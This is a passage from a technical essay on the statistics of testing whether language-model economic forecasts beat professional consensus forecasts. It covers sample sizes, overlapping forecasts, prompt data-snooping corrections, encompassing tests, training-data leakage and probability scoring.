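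Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated a million pairs of error series to find how large the gap between two forecasters' mean squared errors (MSEs) must be to be statistically significant. When the two forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.9 and no persistence from one period to the next, one forecaster's MSE had to be 29 percent lower than the other's with 20 outcomes, 21 percent lower with 40, and 15 percent lower with 80. When each forecaster's errors were also strongly persistent, the figures rose to 51, 45 and 37 percent. Heavier tails in the error distribution made little difference when the two forecasters' errors were highly correlated.

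These thresholds apply to the gap observed in the sample. If the true gap equaled the threshold, the observed gap would fall below it about half the time, so a test needs more data to reach 80 percent power.

### Models retire before the data arrive

Companies usually replace their models before a researcher can collect this many outcomes. In 18 months, a researcher can collect 18 monthly inflation figures or six quarterly GDP figures. With 18 outcomes and a correlation of 0.9, the test would have 80 percent power only if the model's RMSE were roughly half the consensus's. With a correlation of 0.98, the model's RMSE would have to be about 30 percent below the consensus's.

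The live test by Alam and colleagues had 14 monthly outcomes. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which tests machine-learning forecasts of inflation, has 204 to 208 observations, describes that sample as "modest" and applies a small-sample correction. Backtests could supply that many outcomes for a language model, but most of them would have been covered in its training data.

Researchers could instead test a policy, such as always using a company's newest model with the same prompt. The policy can run for a decade even if no single model does. But the result would describe the policy as a whole, and the newest model could be better or worse than the average of its predecessors. An open model can also run for a decade, though few people may be interested in its accuracy by then.

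The ordinary test doesn't allow for repeated checks, so checking the results after every release and stopping as soon as the model is significantly ahead makes a false positive more likely. In simulations of interval forecasts, *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) found that the Diebold–Mariano test had 74 to 84 percent power at sample sizes planned for 80 percent. A sequential method, which permits repeated checks, needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many rounds for the same power. At those ratios, a comparison that needs 45 quarters with the ordinary test would need about 85 to 150 with the sequential method.

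### Repeated answers and overlapping forecasts

Repeated answers to the same question add very little independent evidence. Suppose that a researcher has n releases and K answers for each, and that the loss differentials of two answers for the same release have a correlation of ρ. If different releases are independent, the answers are worth

effective number = nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent observations. For example, hourly queries in the week before each of 12 releases give 2,016 answers. If ρ is 0.95, these are worth 12.6 observations. A researcher who treated all 2,016 as independent would calculate a standard error about 13 times too small.

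Forecasts made at different horizons are also scored against the same outcomes. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici scored 75 of PaLM's forecasts against only 17 quarterly inflation figures. Each figure measures the change in prices over a year, so the sample contains about four non-overlapping years.

Overlap between forecast periods also raises the number of outcomes a test needs. When forecasts of inflation over the next four quarters are made every quarter, overlap alone multiplies the long-run variance by 2.75. The number of quarters needed to detect a 20 percent lower RMSE then rises from 45 to about 124, or 31 years.

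### More countries, series and months

Monthly nowcasts provide three times as many outcomes as quarterly ones, and most of the surprise in each release is unrelated to earlier surprises. Monthly forecasts for a year ahead add much less information because successive forecasts have eleven of their twelve months in common.

Researchers can also add countries or economic series. Let c be the average correlation between the loss differentials of two countries on the same date. If every country's loss differential has variance V, the average across N countries has variance

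V × [c + (1 − c)/N]

With ten countries and a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls to 0.37V, so a test that needed 45 quarters of data now needs about 17. More countries would help only a little, because the variance cannot fall below 0.3V. The same formula applies to different series within a country, once they are on a common scale. Using both CPI and PCE inflation adds little because they contain many of the same prices. Adding unemployment to a test of inflation forecasts probably helps more, but the test then measures general forecasting skill rather than skill at forecasting inflation.

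The simplest valid method is to average the loss differentials across countries on each date and apply the usual test to the averages. This is a form of clustering by date, and it counts each quarter as one observation, however many countries the data cover.

In *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020) used this and related methods to compare IMF and OECD growth forecasts for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016, with 551 forecasts from each institution. The loss differentials were far from independent across countries, and they identified six common factors in them. One factor reflected the financial crisis. In 13 countries, it favored the OECD in 2008 and the IMF during the recovery.

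Overall, the two institutions were about equally accurate, and no test showed a significant difference. When countries were tested individually using absolute errors, the difference was significant at the 10 percent level in five of the 29, but about three would be expected by chance.

Akgun and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort the countries into two groups by their loss differentials, and found significant differences between the institutions. That result is much weaker than it looks, because an algorithm that groups countries by which institution forecast them better will find groups with a clear winner even in random data. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) shows that ordinary tests are invalid after this kind of grouping and develops a correction.

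Adding countries can't fully make up for a short period. In simulations with 20 dates and 10 countries, one of the tests by Akgun and colleagues that allows for common shocks found a false difference 9.9 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. With 100 countries, the rate was still 8.6 percent.

### When one episode decides the result

The power calculation assumes that errors are about the same size throughout the sample, but macroeconomic errors aren't. In *The bewildering effects of COVID-19 and other recessions on forecast accuracy measurements*, Siliverstovs compared nowcasts of euro-area GDP growth from a dynamic factor model with a simple average of past growth.

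| Period | MSE, average of past growth | MSE, factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Expansions, 2006 to 2020 | 0.066 | 0.088 |
| Recessions, without the pandemic | 2.146 | 0.577 |
| Recessions, with the pandemic | 24.482 | 9.030 |

From 2006 to 2019, the factor model's MSE was 61 percent lower overall but 33 percent higher in expansions, which made up most of the sample. The averages also imply that the first three quarters of 2020 account for more than 90 percent of the simple benchmark's total squared error from 2006 to 2020. Any comparison that includes those quarters mostly measures how two forecasters handled the pandemic. *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (2019) found a similar pattern in the United States between 1985 and 2011, when a few recession quarters accounted for most of a more complex model's advantage.

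A single quarter can also determine whether a result is significant. Ashley compared two models of US wheat consumption over 16 quarters. One had a 19 percent lower MSE than the other, a difference that was significant at the 5 percent level. Without the third quarter of 1996, when both models made an unusually large error, the difference fell to 15 percent and was no longer significant.

Researchers should keep difficult quarters in the evaluation, because central banks most need accurate forecasts in a crisis. They should report the result with and without each major episode, and define the episodes before comparing the forecasts. For US inflation, the episodes should include at least the pandemic quarters of 2020 and the surge that began in 2021, the year that produced about three-fourths of PaLM's advantage. If a model wins only when one episode is included, the result is evidence only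 of how well it forecasts in that episode.

### Forecasters whose accuracy changes

A forecaster's relative accuracy may also change gradually or reverse. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, notes that both the SPF and Federal Reserve staff predicted too little inflation in the 1970s and too much for two decades after 1980. An average over the whole period would hide this reversal.

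Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test checks for such changes. It calculates the Diebold–Mariano statistic in a window of fixed length, moves the window forward one period at a time, and takes the largest absolute value. Because the test uses many windows, its critical value is higher than 1.96, at about 2.8 when the window covers half of the sample and about 3.0 when it covers 30 percent.

Suppose that a model beats the consensus by an average of 0.6 in the first 40 quarters and loses by 0.6 in the next 40, and that the loss differential has a standard deviation of 1 within each half. The overall mean is zero, so the ordinary test finds nothing. Over all 80 quarters the variance is 1 + 0.6² = 1.36, so the statistic for the first 40 is

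0.6 × √40 / √1.36 = 3.25

which is above the critical value of 2.8. The reversal also raises the variance used by the ordinary test, from 1 to 1.36. This is why Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, found that the ordinary test becomes too cautious when the average loss differential changes over time, and may miss real differences.

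Rossi also describes a test for a single reversal. For every possible date of the change, it checks whether the average loss differential is zero both before and after. In one of Rossi's examples, tests of average performance detected no difference between a random walk and a model that predicts the dollar–pound exchange rate from interest rates, but the fluctuation test showed that the model had forecast better for part of the period.

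These tests need long samples. With 17 quarters, a 30 percent window would contain only five outcomes. For a sample this short, a plot of the cumulative loss differential is more useful because it shows whether the model gained its lead steadily or in a few months.

### The best of twenty prompts

Testing many prompts makes it more likely that one will win by luck. Suppose that a researcher tries 20 prompts, all exactly as accurate as the consensus. In a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, each has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing significantly better. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

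1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40

Prompts given to the same model usually produce similar forecasts, which lowers the risk of a false positive. That risk is about 21 percent if the test statistics have a correlation of 0.5, and about 8 percent if the correlation is 0.9. Trying several models, horizons and periods as well would raise it again. If the results are independent and no significance test is used, the best of the 20 prompts will almost always have a lower MSE than the consensus.

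White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, calls this problem "practically unavoidable" with economic time series because there is usually only one history to study. The reality check tests whether the best forecaster is better than luck would explain:

1. Calculate the average loss differential against the consensus for every combination of prompt, model and horizon that anyone tried, and find the largest.
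2. Draw dates at random from the sample, usually in blocks of neighboring dates, until the new sample is as long as the old one. Keep all the forecasts for a date together.
3. Recalculate each average and subtract its original value, so that no combination has a real advantage. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest result is at least as high as the original one.

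The method keeps each date's forecasts together, so it allows for the similarity between prompts. But adding very bad or erratic prompts can make a good one harder to detect. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) reduces this problem by dividing each average by its standard error and limiting the influence of clearly inferior forecasters. Neither test can correct for prompts the researchers tried but didn't report.

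The model confidence set instead shows how many of the candidates could still be the best. The procedure tests whether all of them are equally accurate, removes the worst if they are not, and repeats this until it finds no significant difference. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, point out that uninformative data leave many models in the set, so remaining in a large set is very weak evidence that a language model forecasts well. In an earlier version of the paper, *Model confidence sets for forecasting models* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2005), the set for US inflation after 1984 was large, although it excluded a no-change forecast.

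Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020), in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, studied Bloomberg survey forecasts of 14 US variables, with 111 to 254 observations for each. In separate tests, up to three firms per variable were significantly more accurate than the average forecast. Correcting for the number of firms left only two such results, one for consumption growth and one for payroll employment. With performance averaged across variables, no firm was significantly better than the average forecast and 36 were significantly worse.

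In *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010) reached a similar conclusion about the SPF by comparing the panelists' records with the spread that luck alone would produce. They found a small group that did unusually badly, but little evidence that any of the others had superior ability. A language model that fails to beat the consensus is therefore in the same position as nearly every professional economist.

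### No significant difference is not equality

A test with few outcomes will usually find no significant difference, even between forecasters of quite different skill. Suppose a model and the consensus have the same MSE over 12 quarters, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The 90 percent confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −45 to +45 percent of the consensus's MSE. After 40 quarters, it runs from about −23 to +23 percent.

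To show that two forecasters are about equally accurate, researchers have to choose an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out that the model is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. An uninformative sample gives a wide interval and so can't support a claim of equivalence.

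The table shows how many independent outcomes a test needs for an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence when the two forecasters are equally accurate.

| Margin, as a share of the consensus's MSE | r = 0.9 | r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 650 | 136 |
| 20% | 163 | 34 |

Showing that a model is at least as good as the professionals takes less data, because the test only has to rule out that the model is worse. With a margin of 20 percent, this requires about 118 outcomes if the model's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the consensus's, and 25 if the correlation is 0.98. A little over two years of monthly nowcasts could therefore be enough at the higher correlation, but many models with errors that similar would be using the consensus itself.

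The equivalence margin should be smaller than the amount by which the consensus is more accurate than a simple rule, because otherwise the rule could also count as equivalent to the professionals. No margin meets this condition when a simple rule is as accurate as the SPF, as it was for inflation beyond the current quarter in Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir's comparison.

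## Bias, probabilities and information beyond the consensus

A model that is less accurate than the consensus can still improve it. If the model's forecasts reflect information the economists missed, a weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either one alone.

### What a departure from the consensus is worth

Let a be the surprise, and let d be the model's departure from the consensus, meaning its forecast minus the consensus forecast. (This d is not the loss differential of the Diebold–Mariano test.) The consensus misses by a and the model misses by a − d, so

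consensus MSE − model MSE = E[a²] − E[(a − d)²] = 2E[ad] − E[d²]

where E is the average over many outcomes. Departures in the direction of the surprise help the model, but every departure also has a cost equal to its square. Now define

b = E[ad] / E[d²]

The difference between the two MSEs is then (2b − 1)E[d²], so the model beats the consensus only if b is above one half.

The ratio b measures how much of a typical departure turns out to be right. If b is 0.3 and the model's inflation forecast is 0.2 points above the consensus, the best guess is that inflation will come in 0.06 points above the consensus. A forecaster who adds only a fraction w of each departure to the consensus has an MSE of

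E[a²] − (2wb − w²)E[d²]

which is lowest when w equals b. As an invented example, suppose that b is 0.3 and that surprises and departures are equally large, with E[a²] = E[d²] = 0.04.

| Forecast | MSE | Relative MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.0400 | 1.00 |
| Model | 0.0560 | 1.40 |
| Simple average of the two | 0.0380 | 0.95 |
| Consensus plus 0.3d | 0.0364 | 0.91 |

The model alone is much less accurate than the consensus, but adding 0.3d to the consensus improves it by 9 percent. Even a simple average of the model and consensus forecasts is more accurate than the consensus, as it is whenever b is above one quarter.

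| Value of b | What it means |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | The departures tend to point the wrong way |
| 0 | The model adds nothing to the consensus |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | The model adds information but is less accurate than the consensus |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | The model is more accurate, but its departures are too large |
| 1 | The departures are the right size |
| Above 1 | The departures are too small |

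In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues derive the same condition for their stock-based score. When they scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the released surprises, their figures for July and August 2026 imply that b was about −0.8 with the plain prompt and about 0.9 for the team of agents, which departed much less from the consensus. When b is negative, shrinking the departures can reduce the error they add but cannot make the forecasts beat the consensus. One month of releases is too little data to treat either value as a stable property of the model.

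A very high b in a backtest is a warning sign that the model may be remembering outcomes. If a model repeats the consensus except that memory moves each answer a fraction λ of the way to the outcome, then d = λa and b = 1/λ, so a 10 percent leak gives a b of 10. A skilled forecaster whose departures from the consensus were always in the right direction would have little reason to keep them so small. Any leak tends to raise b, so only live forecasts or chronologically consistent models can give a trustworthy estimate.

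### Encompassing tests

One forecast encompasses another if the second adds nothing useful to it. Here, the consensus encompasses the model if b is zero. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, found that the natural regression test of this is unreliable when forecast errors are not normally distributed. Their alternative uses the Diebold–Mariano method to test whether the average of a × d across outcomes is above zero. The same corrections for short samples and overlapping forecasts apply, and the same problems arise. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse found that negative variance estimates are about as common in encompassing tests as in tests of equal accuracy.

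Clark and West's adjustment is closely related. It adds d² to the difference in squared errors, which leaves 2ad. It therefore tests whether a prompted model adds information rather than whether it is more accurate.

It can take less data to show that a model is informative than to show that it is less accurate than the consensus. In the example above, with normally distributed and independent outcomes, a one-sided encompassing test at the 5 percent level needs about 75 outcomes for 80 percent power, while a one-sided test of whether the same model is less accurate needs about 150. Both numbers far exceed the 14 months in the live test by Alam and colleagues.

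The Economics Network, which supports economics teaching at British universities, describes two other versions. Fair and Shiller's regression explains the outcome with both forecasts at once:

outcome = α + β₁ × consensus + β₂ × model + error

If β₂ is clearly different from zero, the model adds information. Chong and Hendry's test checks whether one forecast can explain the other's errors. The constant α allows for a model that is consistently too high or too low. Suppose a model is always exactly 0.3 points too high. Its MSE is 0.09, which may be several times the consensus's, but subtracting 0.3 from every forecast would make it perfect. Without a constant, the bias inflates E[d²] and pushes b toward zero, which hides the information the model adds.

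The same idea works with a much weaker benchmark than the consensus. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *Statistical tests of the predictive content*, test whether forecasts beyond some horizon still contain any information by comparing their MSE with the variance of the variable. If a model fails this test a year ahead, its forecasts at that horizon are no better than a constant.

### Why estimated weights often lose to a simple average

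If b were known, using it would never do harm, but in practice researchers have to estimate it. In the example, estimating b from n past outcomes adds about 0.036/(n − 2) to the expected MSE, while the ideal weight lowers it by only 0.0036. With fewer than about 12 outcomes, the estimated weight is expected to do worse than ignoring the model. It needs about 25 outcomes, or six years of quarterly data, to beat the simple average of the model and the consensus, which requires no estimation.

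The problem gets worse with more forecasters. Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts in 1969, and Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give the general formula:

weights = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

Here 1 is a column of ones and Σ is a table of the variances and covariances of the forecasters' errors. For a panel of 32 economists, Σ has 528 separate entries, and a quarterly survey adds only four rounds of data a year. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages usually do as well as or better than more elaborate schemes, a result that forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle.

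In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested many alternatives to a simple average of the ECB SPF forecasts, including weights based on past accuracy. Few of these alternatives beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but it weakened when they allowed for the number of alternatives they had tried.

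Estimation error may not be the only cause of the puzzle. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) distinguish between combining forecasts to match the best one and combining them to beat all of them, and argue that using a method designed for the wrong goal can itself produce the puzzle. They suggest including the simple average among the candidate forecasts. A cautious way to start with a language model is to give its forecast a small fixed weight, chosen before the test, and change that weight only after several years of live data.

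### A language model that combines the experts

Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, used Alibaba's Qwen, a language model, to combine forecasts. They gave it the individual ECB SPF forecasts and actual outcomes for the previous three quarters. They prompted it to give more weight to accurate experts, correct for experts who reacted late, and consider recent trends in the outcomes. Qwen returned a single number for each date.

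They compared the logarithm of Qwen's error with the logarithm of the simple average's error. The table shows their estimates converted into percentage differences in the typical error.

| Variable | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All three variables | 11% lower (p = 0.016) | 6% lower (p = 0.42) |
| GDP growth | 23% lower (p = 0.03) | 11% higher (p = 0.40) |
| HICP inflation | 3% lower (p = 0.66) | 4% lower (p = 0.66) |
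| Unemployment | 6% lower (p = 0.015) | 24% lower (p = 0.16) |

The GDP result depends on how errors are measured. The main measure divides each error by the actual figure. That figure is the same for both methods, so the division shouldn't affect the comparison, and for inflation and unemployment it doesn't. But for GDP growth one year ahead, Qwen's advantage falls from 23 to 12 percent without the division and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.088). A possible reason is that the formula gives a negative number when growth is negative. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the main comparison may leave out recessions.

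Logarithms also give a lot of weight to easy quarters. Reducing an error from 0.02 to 0.01 points counts as much as reducing one from 4 points to 2, so a method could score better on this measure and still have a higher MSE.

The gain also depends on the model and the prompt. With DeepSeek in place of Qwen, the overall one-year advantage was 8 percent (p = 0.092), and the unemployment forecasts were slightly worse than the simple average. When Ren and Wang removed any one of the three instructions from Qwen's prompt, the advantage shrank to 3 or 4 percent and was not significant.

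Leakage is the most serious concern, because the prompt named the date, Qwen's training text probably covered most of the outcomes, and Ren and Wang ran no leakage test. Newer versions of Qwen and DeepSeek failed Eliseev and Seleznev's fake date tests.

The prompt itself may also have leaked later data to the model. Ren and Wang print Qwen's explanation of its combined forecast for the fourth quarter of 1999, which judges the experts by the actual figure for the third quarter, 3.1. If "fourth quarter" means the period being forecast, the experts had answered about a year earlier, before anyone knew the third-quarter figure. If it means the survey date, the "actual figure for the third quarter" is the one that experts in the previous survey were forecasting, and it was still at least several months away. On either reading, Qwen had information that the experts lacked. Such a figure would be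 very helpful, because an annual growth rate usually changes little from one quarter to the next.

Not all of the evidence fits this explanation, because leakage should also have helped with inflation forecasts and two-year forecasts, where Qwen had no significant advantage. A better test would use only outcomes published by the survey deadline and would include a formula that does what the prompt describes, such as one with weights based on the past three errors.

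### Testing for bias and wasted information

Without a consensus to compare with, researchers can still check whether a forecaster's own errors are predictable. Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed the standard regression in 1969:

outcome = α + β × forecast + error

For a good forecaster, α is 0 and β is 1. Suppose instead that α is 1 and β is 0.5. When the forecast is 2 percent, the outcome averages 2 percent, but when the forecast is 4 percent, the outcome averages only 3 percent. The forecasts move too much, and anyone who knows the two coefficients can correct them.

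A long sample can hide biases that change over time, as with the SPF's inflation forecasts before and after 1980. But a sample that is too short can show a bias that doesn't last. A test that covers only 2021 and 2022 would find a large bias in the SPF, but correcting for it would have made the panel's good forecasts in the following year worse.

In 1987, William Nordhaus proposed a different test, which compares successive forecasts of the same figure and doesn't require outcomes. For example, the SPF median for growth in the fourth quarter of 2026 rose by 0.7 points between the second- and third-quarter surveys. If the panel had used all its information, that increase would not help predict whether the next revision would be up or down. If increases tend to follow increases, forecasters are reacting too slowly.

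Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression, from 2015, combines the two ideas by relating the forecast error to the latest revision:

outcome − forecast = α + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + error

A positive β indicates underreaction, because the outcome tends to be higher than the forecast even after an upward revision, while a negative β indicates overreaction. A positive β could arise simply because a share s of the panel hasn't updated its forecasts since the last survey. The average forecast then moves only part of the way to the up-to-date forecast, and β equals s/(1 − s). If half of the panel hasn't updated, β is 1. The consensus can therefore underreact even if every economist who updates does so correctly.

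### How sampling noise imitates overreaction

These tests need care with language models because the answers vary at random. Suppose that a model's underlying forecast is efficient and that news changes it with variance N from one date to the next. If each recorded answer also contains independent noise with variance V, an answer that happens to be too high tends to follow an upward revision and precede a downward one. The expected coefficient in both Nordhaus's test and Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression is then

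−V / (N + 2V)

instead of zero. With V equal to N, it is −0.33, which looks like strong overreaction. Averaging 20 answers per date brings it to about −0.05.

In experiments with artificial data, researchers generate a random series, show a model the first 40 values and ask for the next two, then reveal one more value and ask again. The design comes from experiments with people by Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues. Its great advantage is that the model cannot have memorized the outcomes. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a language model overreacted, most strongly for series that return quickly to their average and least for random walks, the same pattern found in people.

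Sampling noise alone could produce that pattern. If a fraction ρ of each shock lasts into the next period and shocks have variance σ², the forecast revision after one new value should have variance N = ρ²σ². If sampling noise adds variance V = 0.1σ² to each forecast, the expected coefficient is −0.08 for a random walk (ρ = 1) and −0.42 for a series with ρ = 0.2.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) measures the persistence (ρ) implied by forecasts, which noise should not distort. If a series is 2 points above its average and ρ is 0.5, the right forecast is 1 point above average. A forecaster who predicts 1.6 points above is treating ρ as 0.8. The implied persistence was close to the true value for large, advanced models, while smaller models made errors similar to people's. The measure is harder to apply to real economic data, because no one knows the true persistence and it changes over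 time.

GPT-5's adjustments to its own calculations in LiveMacroEval may be another source of inefficiency. Zhao and colleagues found 604 explanations that contained both a calculation and a forecast, and the two differed in about 70 percent of them. In one, GPT-5 started with first-quarter GDP of 24,066 billion dollars, added 1.3 percent to get 24,379 billion, and then reduced this "modestly" to 24,050 billion, which implied that GDP would fall. The 1.3 percent was an annual rate, so the correct figure for the next quarter was about 24,144 billion. Their arithmetic check would not catch this mistake, because the multiplication was correct. Researchers could test such adjustments in the same way as departures from the consensus, with the model's own calculation as the benchmark.

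### Expectations from newspaper headlines

*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023) applied Coibion and Gorodnichenko's approach to expectations generated by GPT-3.5. The model classified 300 randomly chosen Wall Street Journal headlines per month from 1984 to 2021, using the labeling method that *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* later followed. Bybee used the balance of "increase" over "decrease" labels in the quarter before each SPF survey.

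This balance was barely correlated with the level of SPF forecasts (0.07 across all variables) but more correlated with their revisions (0.26, and 0.34 for CPI inflation). That makes sense, because headlines mostly contain news and forecasters revise their forecasts in response to news.

Bybee then looked at what predicts the SPF's errors. The table shows correlations, with t-statistics in parentheses.

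| Variable | SPF revision and SPF error | GPT-3.5 balance and SPF error |
|---|---|---|
| CPI inflation | 0.20 (1.28) | 0.32 (1.70) |
| GDP growth | −0.07 (−0.62) | 0.06 (0.49) |
| Unemployment | −0.27 (−2.10) | 0.19 (2.58) |
| 3-month Treasury bill | 0.35 (4.67) | 0.19 (2.25) |
| Eleven variables together | 0.12 (1.31) | 0.14 (2.39) |

The professionals clearly underreacted on the Treasury bill rate. The negative figure for unemployment comes from the pandemic. Without the pandemic data, Bybee's results agree with earlier findings of underreaction.

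Bybee concludes that GPT-3.5's expectations show the same underreaction as the professionals'. But both columns use the SPF's errors, and GPT-3.5 produced no numerical forecasts from which to calculate its own. The second column is closer to an encompassing test. It suggests that headlines available before the survey contained information that the consensus had not fully used, and a useful model would detect such information.

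Leakage would produce the same result, since GPT-3.5's training data covered most of the outcomes. Bybee checked for this in two ways. For five quarters after the model's training cut-off in September 2021, the balance had a correlation of 0.61 with SPF revisions. When Bybee related the balance to both SPF revisions and actual outcomes, the outcomes added almost nothing. These checks make it unlikely that leakage explains the link with revisions. They are less convincing for the link with errors, which Bybee didn't test after the cut-off. The second check could also easily miss a weak connection with the unpredictable part of the outcomes, because most of their variation was predictable.

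In a discussion of a later version, Chaudhry (2025) suggested feeding the model irrelevant headlines, such as celebrity gossip, and forcing it to choose between an increase and a decrease. Any tendency to favor one answer would reveal a built-in bias. Chaudhry also suggested keeping only the part of the model's output that language models trained on earlier text can reproduce, which would remove much of the leakage.

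### Why repeated answers are not a probability forecast

A central bank needs to know the most likely inflation figure and how likely inflation is to exceed 4 percent. The spread of a model's answers to a repeated question is a poor measure of its uncertainty, because it mostly reflects the randomness of the sampling. At temperature zero the spread almost disappears, although future inflation is just as uncertain.

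The March 2026 CPI forecasts in LiveMacroEval show how misleading the spread of a model's answers can be as a measure of uncertainty. From April 2 to 7, the middle half of Qwen3-80B's hourly answers spanned only 0.05 percentage points around a median of 2.65 percent, but inflation was 3.3 percent. Assuming a normal distribution with that spread, the outcome was more than 17 standard deviations from the median. GPT-5 had the widest range of the four models, at 0.40 points, and the outcome was still 2.7 standard deviations from its median.

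Disagreement among economists has a similar weakness, because a panel can agree closely and all be wrong. The SPF therefore also asks its members for probabilities. For core CPI inflation, which excludes food and energy, they give the chance that the rate from one fourth quarter to the next will fall in each of several ranges, mostly half a percentage point wide. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the average probabilities.

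Researchers can put the same question to a language model on the same date, with the same ranges. They should ask for all the probabilities in one answer, decide in advance what to do if these don't add up to 100 percent, and average the probabilities over repeated answers. They can instead ask for percentiles, such as the rate that inflation has a 10 percent chance of exceeding. Where the SPF has no matching question, as for the next monthly CPI figure, a simple benchmark is a normal distribution centered on the consensus, with the standard deviation of past surprises.

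### Scoring probabilities

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. Two such rules are common in economics.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the range containing the outcome. Higher (less negative) scores are better. The score does not depend on how the remaining probability is distributed.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole distribution with the outcome. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the figure will be x or lower, and y is the outcome, then

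CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score is in percentage points, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number it equals the absolute error, so it allows a direct comparison with point forecasts.

When a forecast gives probabilities for ranges, researchers can approximate the CRPS by adding up the probabilities from the lowest range upward and comparing this running total with the outcome's, which is 0 below the range containing the outcome and 1 from that range upward. They square the difference at each range, add up the squares, and multiply by the width of a range. In this invented example, core inflation turns out to be 3.1 percent.

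| Range | SPF | Model | SPF running total | Model running total | Outcome running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2.5 to 2.9 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3.5 or more | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The log scores are ln 0.25 = −1.39 for the SPF and ln 0.14 = −1.97 for the model. For the SPF, the squared differences add up to 0.0025 + 0.0625 + 0.4225 + 0.01 = 0.4975, and multiplying by 0.5 gives a CRPS of about 0.25 points. The model's CRPS is about 0.36 points. Both forecasts give the highest probability to the same range, so comparing only their most likely ranges would produce a tie, but the SPF scores better on both measures because its forecast was less certain.

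If inflation had been 2.7 percent, the model would have scored much better than the professionals on both measures. If it had been 1.8 percent, the model's log score would have been minus infinity, because the model had assigned that range zero probability, and no later score could have offset it. Researchers should therefore set a minimum probability, such as 0.1 percent, before the test begins. The CRPS doesn't need a minimum, because a zero probability doesn't make it infinite. Once both forecasters have a score for each outcome, researchers can apply the usual tests of equal accuracy to the differences.

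Scores combine calibration and sharpness, which are worth checking separately. A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. For a full distribution, calibration means that outcomes fall evenly across its percentiles, with a tenth below the 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. Calibration alone is not enough, since someone who always gives the historical distribution of inflation may be well calibrated and still tell a central bank nothing new. Wang and colleagues therefore also stress sharpness, the narrowness of the distribution.

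Checking calibration requires many outcomes. With 20 independent outcomes, a perfectly calibrated 80 percent range will contain between 13 and 19 of them about 96 percent of the time. A test of that size can't distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from one whose ranges are somewhat too narrow or too wide.

The SPF's averaged probability distribution also tends to be wide because it includes the disagreement among economists as well as each economist's own uncertainty. If each economist's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and their central forecasts differ with a standard deviation of 0.3, the averaged distribution has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.58. The extra width improves the forecast if the individual economists are overconfident and worsens it if they are not. A language model's repeated answers differ much less, so averaging them does little to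 correct overconfidence.

Almost nothing is known about how well language models would do on such a test. The studies that compare prompted models with professional forecasters ask for single numbers. LiveMacroEval's prompt tells the model to deal with any uncertainty by "choosing your best numeric estimate". Bybee's prompt asked for a confidence level between 0 and 1 with each label, but the balance statistic doesn't use it. ForecastBench scores probabilities, but only for yes-or-no questions.
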